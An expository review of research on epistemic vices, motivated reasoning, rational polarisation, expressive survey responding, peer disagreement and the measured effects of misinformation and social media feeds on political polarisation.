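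Careless or dishonest survey answers may have affected Meyer and colleagues' results on education. More educated participants had higher vice scores and believed more misinformation, which the team had not expected and could not explain. Among the 288 people without a bachelor's degree, the correlation between vice and belief in the Covid myths was 0.48 instead of 0.76. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* examines a similar puzzle on another survey platform, where people who said they had postgraduate degrees seemed especially prone to agree with false claims. The pattern vanished on a better survey panel. The paper attributes it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and reports that attention checks did not fully solve the problem. If some of Meyer and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers also invented a degree and clicked "agree" throughout, that could explain both why participants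 who reported more education scored higher and why the correlation was weaker among those without a degree.

The best evidence for the scale comes from people who cannot have agreed with every statement on it. In the Covid study, 264 participants scored high for rigidity but low for indifference, so they must have rejected many of the statements about not caring for knowledge. On average they rated the myths 1.94 out of 5, where 1 means "definitely false", while the 536 people who scored low on both vices averaged 1.31. People who scored high on both averaged 3.48, but that group would also include people who tend to agree with any statement.

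The results for the 264 rigid but curious people are also relevant to the dispute about whether vices require bad motives. These people said they wanted knowledge, but they believed more myths than less rigid people who were equally willing to learn, as Cassam would expect.

### Do people know their own vices?

Closed-mindedness may keep people from noticing that they are closed-minded. Cassam calls vices that are hard to detect in this way stealthy. Meyer and colleagues expect that poor self-knowledge and the wish to look good make the link between vice and misinformation seem weaker than it is. That is plausible if rigid people deny being rigid. But someone who agrees that "I tend to be too confident in my opinions" may also be showing some humility. Studies of intellectual humility differ on how closely people's descriptions of themselves match other people's descriptions of them.

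The scale's results also come from people who answered all the questions at about the same time, so they can't show whether the vices or the beliefs came first. A man may accept conspiracy theories because he is rigid, or he may have become rigid because he believed a conspiracy theory in which every critic is a liar. The researchers claim only an association.

The Covid myths also differ from the errors that have mattered most in politics. Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, points out that the study used especially implausible claims, unlike the misinformation that typically reaches the most people. He thinks the study gives no reason to believe that less rigid people would have rejected the story of a stolen election. The conspiracy questionnaire partly meets this objection because it included doubts about Obama's birthplace, which were a serious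 political matter. But the two vices improved predictions least for conspiracy beliefs.

Millar's suspicion has some experimental support. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, describe German studies of invented conspiracy theories. People who reasoned less carefully were more likely to accept the implausible theories, but reasoning style made no difference to acceptance of the plausible ones. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the evidence for a single conspiracy theory. A less rational thinking style was associated with belief in the theory only when the evidence pointed elsewhere.

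This fits Levy's account of bad information environments. If what a voter hears from sources she trusts makes a false claim seem plausible, she may not reject it even if she thinks carefully.

### Open-minded thinking and cognitive reflection

Psychologists have studied two other predictors of false belief for longer. Actively open-minded thinking is a readiness to look for evidence against one's own views and to change them. Researchers measure it with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions". Cognitive reflection is the tendency to stop and check an answer that springs to mind. The standard test includes this problem: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

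Open-minded thinking is closer to an epistemic virtue than performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is. Someone who gets the ball's price wrong in the test's bat-and-ball problem may only be bad at arithmetic, which is not a vice. But the test has right answers, so people can't score well by agreeing with statements or flattering themselves.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 traits in 274 American Democrats and Republicans, who judged 80 political headlines as true or false. People who scored higher for open-minded thinking tended to accept fewer false headlines (a correlation of −0.31). The correlation was weaker for cognitive reflection (−0.19).

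The researchers also separated three reasons why someone might accept a false headline: they may be bad at telling true headlines from false ones, accept most headlines of any kind, or favour those that suit their party. Unlike the Epistemic Vice Scale, this method can distinguish poor judgement from a habit of answering "true". Open-minded thinking and cognitive reflection were both associated with a better ability to tell true from false (0.28 and 0.30 respectively). Both associations appeared again in a second study, in which 222 people, most of them British, judged claims about Covid vaccines. But neither trait was reliably associated with less bias towards people's own side.

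The largest studies also find modest effects. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, combined 145 samples and found an average correlation of −0.19, which means that reflective thinking accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in conspiracy beliefs. Questionnaires and performance tests gave similar results, so the link is unlikely to be due only to how people describe themselves.

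Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news was true. Those who scored higher for analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false. They also showed more partisan bias, according to a summary from the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. More educated people were just as likely as others to fall for misinformation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?*.

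The Epistemic Vice Scale appears to predict beliefs better than both older measures. In the scale's own Covid study, cognitive reflection correlated with belief in the myths at −0.39, about half as strongly as vice did. But a tendency to agree with statements could inflate the correlation for vice much more than the one for cognitive reflection, which is measured by a test with right answers. A fair comparison would use a version of the scale in which agreeing indicates vice on half the statements and its absence on the other half.

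Unlike correlations, experiments can show whether a way of thinking affects beliefs. *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments with 462 and 464 participants. Some participants read a short text about mistakes such as overconfidence and looking only for evidence on one's own side. Afterwards they scored higher for open-minded thinking than those who had not read it, and were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. The experimenters attribute the improvement mainly to open-minded thinking, because higher scores for cognitive reflection did not consistently go with better judgement. However, they measured everything in one sitting, and only a later test could show a lasting change of character. Readers may also have learned from the text which answers a good thinker would give.

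### Is it character or circumstance?

Situationists think circumstances explain people's behaviour better than character does. In a 1970s experiment, seminary students were on their way to give a talk, some of them on the Good Samaritan, when they came across someone who needed help. Whether they stopped depended mainly on whether they thought they were late. In the 1920s, researchers found that pupils who cheated in one school subject were often honest in another. Intellectual traits also seem to vary with circumstances, since people solved word puzzles more creatively after being given sweets or shown a comedy.

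Mark Alfano, one of the scale's three authors, used to defend situationism. *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism* (Peels, 2023) reports that he later withdrew his arguments because many experiments in social psychology had failed to replicate. Peels assumes for the sake of argument that the situationists' experiments are sound, and still thinks the idea of vices can survive them.

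Peels replies, following Cassam, that many vices need less consistency than virtues do. An honest person must be honest nearly all the time, but a man who tortures 40 per cent of his prisoners is cruel. Peels also argues that the experiments show only that robust traits are rare. Between 75 and 85 per cent of people help a stranger in need when nobody else is around, and between 10 and 31 per cent still help when bystanders do nothing. He concludes that this minority has a robust virtue, but seeing someone help once doesn't show that she would help again.

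Robust vices are too rare to explain errors that are common. In the first study of the vice scale, 40 per cent of participants thought at least one of the five conspiracy theories was probably or definitely true, and most of Trump's voters believed the fraud story. Peels thinks the rarity of robust vices is no problem for explaining extreme beliefs, because those are rare too, and that may be true of suicide bombers.

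Another reply to situationism appeals to stability over time. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which people's scores for intellectual humility remained much the same after five months. This is encouraging, but the study used a different scale, and it shows only that people kept describing themselves in the same way. People can also be stable over time without behaving consistently across settings, like a pupil who always cheats in mathematics and never in biology. To answer the situationists, researchers would have to observe how the same people handle evidence in different settings.

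The beliefs that vices are supposed to explain may be less stable than the vices. Graham (2022) found in *Measuring Misperceptions?* that even people who said they were 100 per cent certain of falsehoods about climate change or vaccines gave unstable answers from one survey to the next. A lasting trait cannot fully explain answers that change in this way.

### Peels's conditions for a good vice explanation

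Peels accepts that situationism has something to teach people who explain conspiracism and extremism by vice. He sets three conditions for doing it well.

The first condition is to specify the domain in which someone has the vice. A man who believes any rumour about the government may be sensible about football results, and a religious fundamentalist may be open-minded about technology. The Epistemic Vice Scale doesn't meet this condition, because its statements are about "issues" and "things" in general. A voter who is rigid only about politics might truthfully disagree with most of them, so the scale would not detect her rigidity.

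Explanations should also specify how consistently someone must show the vice. Peels calls gullibility a low-fidelity vice, since a person who believes wild claims on 30 per cent of the relevant occasions is still gullible. Conformity is a high-fidelity vice, because someone who often disagrees with their leader is not a conformist. The vice scale is worded in terms of what people "tend to" or "often" do. That wording suits closed-mindedness, which arguably requires consistency, but would be a poor way to detect gullibility.

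Finally, a good explanation shows how much is due to vice and how much to circumstances. The scale does better here, because the study behind it compared vice with many other factors. Peels wishes the study had also considered religion and social and economic status, but it did include questions about religion, income and education. It left out what people read and whom their friends believed, which matter most on Levy's account. It did measure trust in experts, which had an effect of −0.18 on belief in conspiracy theories, about as strong as that of indifference. Distrust of experts could come from a vice, from a polluted information environment, or from past experience of being misled.

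Peels adds that explaining why one person holds a belief is different from explaining why millions do. Vices might help explain why the American broadcaster Alex Jones believes in a satanic world government when most Americans don't. They can't explain why so many Americans believed in QAnon in 2023, because other countries and earlier periods also had plenty of dogmatic people. The vice scale compares individuals within one country at one time, so at best it can help explain why one Trump voter believed the fraud story and another didn't, but not why the story spread so widely after 2020.

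## Is partisan disagreement about facts irrational?

Intellectual vices may be too rare to explain errors that millions of people share, but a bias that nearly everyone has could. Many psychologists think motivated reasoning is such a bias. People reason this way when they weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. If these psychologists are right, Democrats and Republicans disagree about facts partly because both reason badly. Some philosophers and economists reply that people who reason well can also end up with very different beliefs, and some survey researchers doubt that partisans believe everything they tell pollsters.

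### The death penalty study

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they opposed it more, by 1.7.

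Other researchers repeated the study online in 2014 with 118 people and got much the same results. But people may be wrong about how far their views have moved. Several teams instead compared people's views before and after they read the evidence, and none found that the two sides had moved apart. The psychologists Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao conclude in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that mixed evidence does make some people's views more extreme, but not often. The original experiment also lacked a comparison group. When the researchers who ran the online version randomly gave people different combinations of studies, supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read.

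The students' ratings are better evidence of bias than their reported changes of mind, but they too can be explained without bias. Someone with good reasons to think that smoking causes cancer should suspect a flaw in a study that finds it harmless. The students may have had worse reasons for their views on deterrence, but the experiment didn't test those reasons.

### Are cleverer partisans more biased?

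In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this bias. They gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and a table of invented results. For some participants, the table showed how patients with a rash had fared with and without a new skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
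|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

*Participants did not see the last column.*

A larger share of the patients who didn't use the cream got better, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and had to say whether crime was more likely to rise or fall in cities with the ban. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that each answer was correct for some of them.

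Numerate people did better on the skin-cream problem whatever their politics, but on the gun-ban problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. Among people with high numeracy scores, those who would welcome the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not, compared with a gap of 25 points among people with low scores.

Dan Kahan, the legal scholar who led the study, thinks numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the calculation only when a glance at the table doesn't give them the answer they want. He adds that this can serve their interests, since one person's opinion has no effect on gun policy but she may lose friends over the wrong one. This resembles Caplan's rational irrationality, except that the reward is other people's approval.

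The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, and most later experiments have not found it. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with about 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the partisan gap. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had objected that earlier failures to replicate came from small, unrepresentative samples. To meet this objection, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) used 2,355 people from a national panel that one of the original authors had accepted as representative enough.

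Each of these participants saw a table about one of five topics, including gun control, health care and immigration. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but this gap was the same for more and less numerate people. On gun control, the less numerate were, if anything, more biased. Stagnaro and colleagues count ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce Kahan's finding, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

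Even the basic partisan gap doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) found Kahan's pattern when they grouped people by their existing opinion of gun control, but not by political identity.

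Making the arithmetic easier can also reduce the bias. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge from a table whether Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for extremism in German towns. People interpreted the table to suit their ideology, but much less so when the researchers added percentages. Many had probably relied on their existing beliefs because the problem was hard.

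These experiments therefore suggest that numerate and less numerate partisans share a modest bias. They provide little evidence that cleverer partisans are more biased, although that may be true of other tasks. In Sultan and colleagues' pooled experiments on news, for example, analytical thinking was associated with greater partisan bias.

### How sensible people can drift apart

Suppose that Ruth and Omar each give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a new law has reduced crime. A newspaper then reports that it has. Ruth thinks the paper is right about such things 80 per cent of the time, while Omar thinks it is right 30 per cent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, they should compare how likely the report would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For Ruth these figures are 0.8 and 0.2, so she should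 now give the claim a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. For Omar they are 0.3 and 0.7, so he should give it 0.3. They now disagree about the law's effect, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning from the report.

Ruth and Omar may trust the paper differently because they have had different experiences of it, or because each has deferred to their own side, as Rini's defence of partisan trust allows. But their trust can also diverge because of the reports themselves. Suppose that both start out thinking the paper equally likely to be good (right 80 per cent of the time) or bad (right 30 per cent of the time). This time Ruth is already 90 per cent sure that the law worked, and Omar is 90 per cent sure that it didn't. When the paper reports that it worked, Ruth should raise her probability that the paper is good from 50 to 69 per cent, and Omar should lower his to 28 per cent.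 If the paper then makes a claim on which neither has an opinion, Ruth should be 64 per cent confident that it is true, and Omar 44 per cent. Bayes' rule therefore requires them to judge the paper by whether it agrees with them, even though this looks like bias.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, used computer simulations to study a community in which everyone judges sources this way. Their real-life example is Lyme disease. Doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, and each camp discounts the other's evidence because one suspects quackery and the other suspects industry influence.

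In the simulations, scientists choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Those who favour the new treatment test it and show everyone their results. Nobody lies or hides data. If they all trust one another's results fully, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth. But O'Connor and Weatherall made each scientist trust a colleague's results less, the more their beliefs differed. In one version, her confidence that the reported results are genuine is

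1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − *p*),

where *d* is the distance between the two scientists' beliefs, *m* sets how fast distrust grows, and *p* is how likely she thought such results were before hearing of them. If *m* is 2 and *p* is 0.75, she is 87.5 per cent confident in results from a colleague whose belief is 0.25 away from hers. At a distance of 0.5 or more, her confidence is just the 75 per cent she started with, so she learns nothing from them.

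Distrust can grow even while everyone is moving towards the truth. Suppose one scientist is 60 per cent confident in the new treatment and another 30 per cent. Good results might raise their confidence to 88 and 45 per cent. The gap has then grown from 30 points to 43, so the sceptic will give the next results less weight. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulations ended in lasting polarisation, 40 per cent in agreement on the truth and 10 per cent in agreement on the falsehood. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a later model in which people consider several questions at once, distrust produces factions whose members agree on all of them. This could help explain why someone's view of gun control often predicts her view of climate change.

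The proportions depend on the settings, and a simulation counts as polarised even if only one scientist holds out. O'Connor and Weatherall call this kind of distrust justifiable but don't claim that it is rational for each scientist. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), which presents a related model, describes its main finding as a "how-possibly" result. The simulations show that honest people could polarise through distrust, but they don't show that American voters did.

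Beliefs can diverge even when people trust a source equally. In Danenberg's example, a liberal and a conservative each divide their confidence among the possible combinations of best economic and immigration policies. They then learn that the best policies on the two issues are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. Each rules out the mixed combinations and keeps the same ratio of confidence between the other two.

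| Best policies | Liberal, before | Liberal, after | Conservative, before | Conservative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both conservative | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

Before the news, the liberal was 62.5 per cent confident in the liberal policy on each issue, counting half of the mixed cases. The news raised her confidence to 75 per cent and moved the conservative just as far the other way. Real voters may rarely get such news. They learn which opinions go together in a party, but parties combine policies partly to win elections and partly because they think the policies are right.

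### Can people rationally predict their own polarisation?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks such models miss the familiar fact that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. When the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford, he could have predicted that his choice would affect his view of a technical dispute on which the two philosophy departments differed. Under standard Bayesian theory, a rational person can't expect her opinion to move in a particular direction, because if she expects good evidence to make her more confident later, she should already be more confident now.

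Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that this rule fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't be sure how they should respond to it. His example is a word puzzle such as ?E?RT. A player who thinks of "heart" knows the puzzle has a solution, but one who finds nothing can't tell whether there is no solution or she has missed an obvious one.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a word puzzle has a solution, and a player finds the solution half the time when there is one. If she finds it, she should be certain that the puzzle has a solution. Dorst thinks her confidence should fall to a third if there is no solution, and rise to two thirds if there is one that she misses, because the letters then look like part of a word, though she can't be sure that they do. Her average confidence should therefore be (¼ × 1) + (¼ × ⅔) + (½ × ⅓), or about 58 per cent, up from 50. In Dorst's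 experiment, average confidence that a coin had landed heads ended at 57.7 per cent among people who saw solvable puzzles when it landed heads, and 36.3 per cent among those who saw them when it landed tails. Others drew marbles from urns, which gives clearer evidence, and their average confidence diverged less.

Looking for flaws in a study is a similar search. A reader who finds a flaw knows to give the study less weight, but one who finds none may have missed one. People who examine their opponents' studies more closely than their own side's therefore tend to grow more confident in their own side, even if each search makes them better informed. The students in Lord and colleagues' study may have done this.

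*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard rule. Suppose a player knows that her confidence that a puzzle has a solution will average 58 per cent, when only half the puzzles have one. She seems to have a reason to be less confident whenever she finds no word. Dorst can reply that lowering her confidence would make her less accurate about puzzles whose solutions she has missed. But he accepts that a large, predictable shift in opinion over many searches cannot meet his own strictest standard, which requires people to expect every change of mind to make them more accurate about every question. He relaxes the standard to let people forget things they don't need to care about. His argument is therefore more convincing about small shifts than about disagreement that grows over years.

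### Telling bias from distrust

Motivated reasoning and differing trust can both lead partisans to disagree after seeing the same evidence, so researchers need to know what people thought beforehand to tell the two apart. If Omar was undecided about a claim and said in advance that the newspaper was right 30 per cent of the time, he should think the claim 30 per cent likely after the paper reports it. If he thinks it only 10 per cent likely, distrust doesn't fully explain his reaction. He can reasonably trust the paper less after an unwelcome report, but only by as much as his earlier beliefs justify.

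Another approach is to ask a question whose answer shouldn't depend on trust. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants what a table showed, not whether it was true, so someone who distrusted the study could still read it correctly. The partisan gap was still about 8 points after they allowed for participants' prior beliefs about the topic. This is fairly good evidence of bias. But someone who can't work out the answer may sensibly guess that the study found what she already believes, and because surveys measure such beliefs only roughly, these guesses may explain some of the remaining gap.

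A cleaner experiment would vary what people want to be true. Researchers could randomly assign participants to receive a bonus if a claim turned out to be true or a bonus if it turned out to be false, then show everyone the same evidence. The two groups would have the same trust and prior beliefs on average, so if they read the evidence differently, their wishes must be the reason. Danenberg's results suggest a further test for cases where people agree about how reliable the evidence is. In those results, Bayesians can move apart on each of several issues, but not in every way on combinations of issues, so surveys about combinations could detect polarisation that is harder to reconcile with good reasoning.

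### Do partisans mean what they say?

All this assumes that people believe what they tell researchers. A Republican who says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may only be expressing her dislike of him. Political scientists call this cheerleading or expressive responding.

In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues tested whether partisans' survey answers reflect their beliefs by paying people for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties differ. In one of their experiments, small payments reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 60 per cent. When participants could also earn a smaller sum by saying they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement seems to have come from people who knew better or had no firm belief. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that survey wording encourages partisan guessing.

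Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a way to detect cheerleading without paying anyone. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when his press secretary was insisting the crowd had been the largest ever, they showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at Trump's inauguration and one of the plainly larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. When they asked which photograph was from which event, 41 per cent of Trump voters matched Trump with the larger crowd, compared with 8 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters. They asked other participants only which photograph showed more people, and 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the one with the smaller crowd, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters.

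Few of that 15 per cent can have believed their answer. But the other 85 per cent of Trump voters did not choose the wrong photograph, though some must have recognised the pictures. People might cheer more readily when the answer is less obvious, so the experiment doesn't show how common cheering is on other questions.

Researchers also disagree about what the payments measure. A participant who wants the money may think harder, in which case her unpaid answer was sincere but careless. Or she may give the answer she expects the researchers to count as correct, while still believing something else. In a study Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar published in 2021, participants who were offered payments still looked for information from sources that suited their party, and many still gave inaccurate answers that flattered it. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that most of the disagreement was genuine.

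Cheerleading probably matters less for the rumours that worry people most. Adam Berinsky's 2018 study of political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, found little of it. James Fahey (2023) encouraged Republicans and independents to answer accurately about fraud in the 2020 election, and this did not make them less likely to say it had happened. Someone who half remembers an unemployment figure can easily choose the answer that flatters her party, and can just as easily change it if she is paid a dollar for a correct answer. But the fraud story had been in the news for months, and many people had made up their minds about it.

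### When half the public disagrees

Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent sure of a political claim and learns that half the public rejects it. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, disagreement between epistemic peers, who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill that is being split evenly. One gets $43 and the other $45. On the conciliatory view, which Christensen defends, each should become much less confident in their own answer, and perhaps consider both answers equally likely.

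Defenders of the steadfast view think that people can sometimes reasonably keep their confidence when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly has argued that if two friends do a sum and only one does it correctly, she has better reason to stand by her answer than the friend who slipped. Peter van Inwagen kept his view of free will although David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, rejected it. Van Inwagen suggested that he might have some insight he could not put into words.

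The conciliatory view is hard to apply in politics because it is unclear who counts as a peer. Adam Elga, who defends a version of the view, points out that opponents on abortion usually disagree about many related moral and factual questions too. Each side thinks the other is wrong about most of these, so neither has to regard the other as a peer. But this lets people ignore their opponents because of their disagreements, much as members of an echo chamber do. If Ruth instead treats every voter as a peer, she will have to become undecided about almost everything the parties dispute, including matters that courts have examined thoroughly.

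If many of the people who disagree with a citizen take their views from the same few leaders, their number is weaker evidence that she is wrong than it seems. The same applies to the people who agree with her. If some of her opponents are guessing or cheerleading for their party when they answer a poll, fewer people really disagree with her than the poll suggests.

The steadfast view has a different problem in politics. On this view, whoever has judged the evidence correctly may stand firm, but both sides think they have. The friends in the restaurant can settle their disagreement with a calculator. Voters who disagree about whether a gun ban reduces crime have no such test, so those who have misread the evidence will feel just as entitled to stand firm.

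Whether disagreement should make someone less confident therefore depends on why people disagree. Someone who knows how the courts ruled on the 2020 fraud claims can remain confident in the election result even though tens of millions of people reject it. Whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime is a harder question, and well-informed people who have studied the evidence still disagree about it. Ruth and her opponents should both be less sure of their answers.

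Ruth and Omar disagree because they trust a newspaper to different degrees, and they can check its record together. If they look up 20 of its past claims and find that 16 were right, Omar will have little reason to keep thinking it is right only 30 per cent of the time.

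## How much misinformation and social media contribute to polarisation

Ruth and Omar can check their newspaper's record because it is a real newspaper. Around the time of the 2016 US presidential election, some websites posed as news outlets, using plausible names and layouts to get misleading stories shared on social media. Many people have since blamed these sites and social media in general for dividing the public. A 2022 article in *The Atlantic* argued that Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and a few other platforms had "dissolved the mortar of trust" in democracies. Misinformation could have divided the public only if many people saw it and it changed their views or their feelings about the other side.

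### What counts as fake news

The philosophers Don Fallis and Kay Mathiesen define fake news as counterfeit news, which gains people's trust by imitating journalism. Most authors use "disinformation" to mean content that someone produces or shares in order to mislead. Luciano Floridi describes propaganda as content intended to persuade without regard for the truth, so a propagandist may use true claims when they are useful. Weatherall and O'Connor review these definitions in *Fake News!* (2023) and doubt that anyone can sharply distinguish the three categories.

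One problem with defining disinformation by intention is that the same words get different labels depending on who shares them. Suppose a man invents a story that a vaccine causes infertility, and a worried mother passes it on. The story is disinformation when he posts it but not when she does, although her friends are just as likely to believe it. Fallis therefore defines disinformation by its function, as misleading content that exists because it misleads, whatever the person sharing it intends. Keith Harris adds that someone spreading disinformation may only want to make the truth harder to find, not to create false beliefs.

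True statements can also mislead. *The Lancet* did publish an article linking vaccines with autism, but mentioning only this omits that the journal retracted the article in 2010 and that hundreds of later studies failed to confirm the link.

The definition of misinformation affects how big the problem looks. Researchers can't observe people's intentions or check every post, so most count visits to websites that fact-checkers or rating firms consider untrustworthy. This method overstates the number of false stories, because such sites also publish true ones. It also misses falsehoods on reputable sites and nearly everything that is true but misleading. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), collects figures showing that the result also depends on the total with which researchers compare these visits.

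| What researchers measured | Share from untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|
| Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Political links seen on Twitter during the 2016 US campaign | 6.7% |
| Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
| Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% |

### Who sees it

All these shares are far below what people imagine. Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Large absolute numbers may have encouraged such high estimates. Before the 2016 election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but they made up only 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

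Averages also hide how unequal exposure is. Around the 2016 election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. If there had been 1,000 users and 1,000 exposures, ten users would have seen 80 links each, and the other 990 would have seen about 200 in total. On YouTube in late 2020, about 6 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to extremist channels.

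These heavy consumers mostly look for such content. Only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers had subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. These viewers were also more likely than others to have previously expressed racial resentment and hostile sexism. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users turned to similar sites, and total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall.

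Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Exposure to misinformation may be higher where reliable news is scarce and platforms do less checking. In 2020, only 13 per cent of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States.

### Misleading truths and powerful speakers

Some researchers think such figures understate the harm of misinformation. According to Scientific American, another commentary in *Nature* calls it a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. One reason to worry is that counts based on fake websites leave out some of the most influential falsehoods. A voter who heard Donald Trump falsely claim on television that the 2020 election was stolen, but never visited a dubious website, would count as having seen no misinformation.

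Budak and colleagues accept this point. Television is still Americans' main source of news, and journalists often spread politicians' false claims to much larger audiences than the claims would have reached online.

Accurate reporting can mislead too. Weatherall and O'Connor, with Aydin Mohseni, have modelled how journalists and algorithms select scientific findings. Reporting only extreme results, or always giving both sides, can leave the public with false beliefs even if every report is true.

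Low exposure to fake websites is therefore poor evidence that the public is well informed. But if politicians and broadcasters spread most of the influential falsehoods, the case against social media is weaker. Social media might still divide people in other ways, for instance by showing them mostly their own side's posts or the other side's worst ones, and experiments can test this.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

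During the 2020 US election campaign, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of many consenting users. The academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some users saw the newest posts first for three months, instead of posts picked by an algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. They also saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The extra misinformation did not make them measurably more polarised, although on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, which might have offset its effect.

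The other experiment was about like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that share a user's politics. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common these sources are. The median American user got 50 per cent of what they saw from like-minded sources and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources, so few saw those sources almost exclusively. Political content made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

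The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users, from late September to late December. These users saw about 92 such posts a day instead of 143. The share of what they saw that came from sources Facebook had caught repeatedly posting misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 per cent. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

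Participants partly offset the change, because they were more likely than people with ordinary feeds to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they did see.

### Reordering the feed on X

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found some effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how often people saw hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without the platform's help. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines, and posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants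 normally saw, though the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained little politics.

The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added more hostile posts to other participants' feeds. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree thermometer than a comparison group did, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of the long-term trend in the United States. But the estimates are rough (the true improvement could be anything from 0.2 to 4 degrees), and the researchers measured the effects only one day after the experiment ended.

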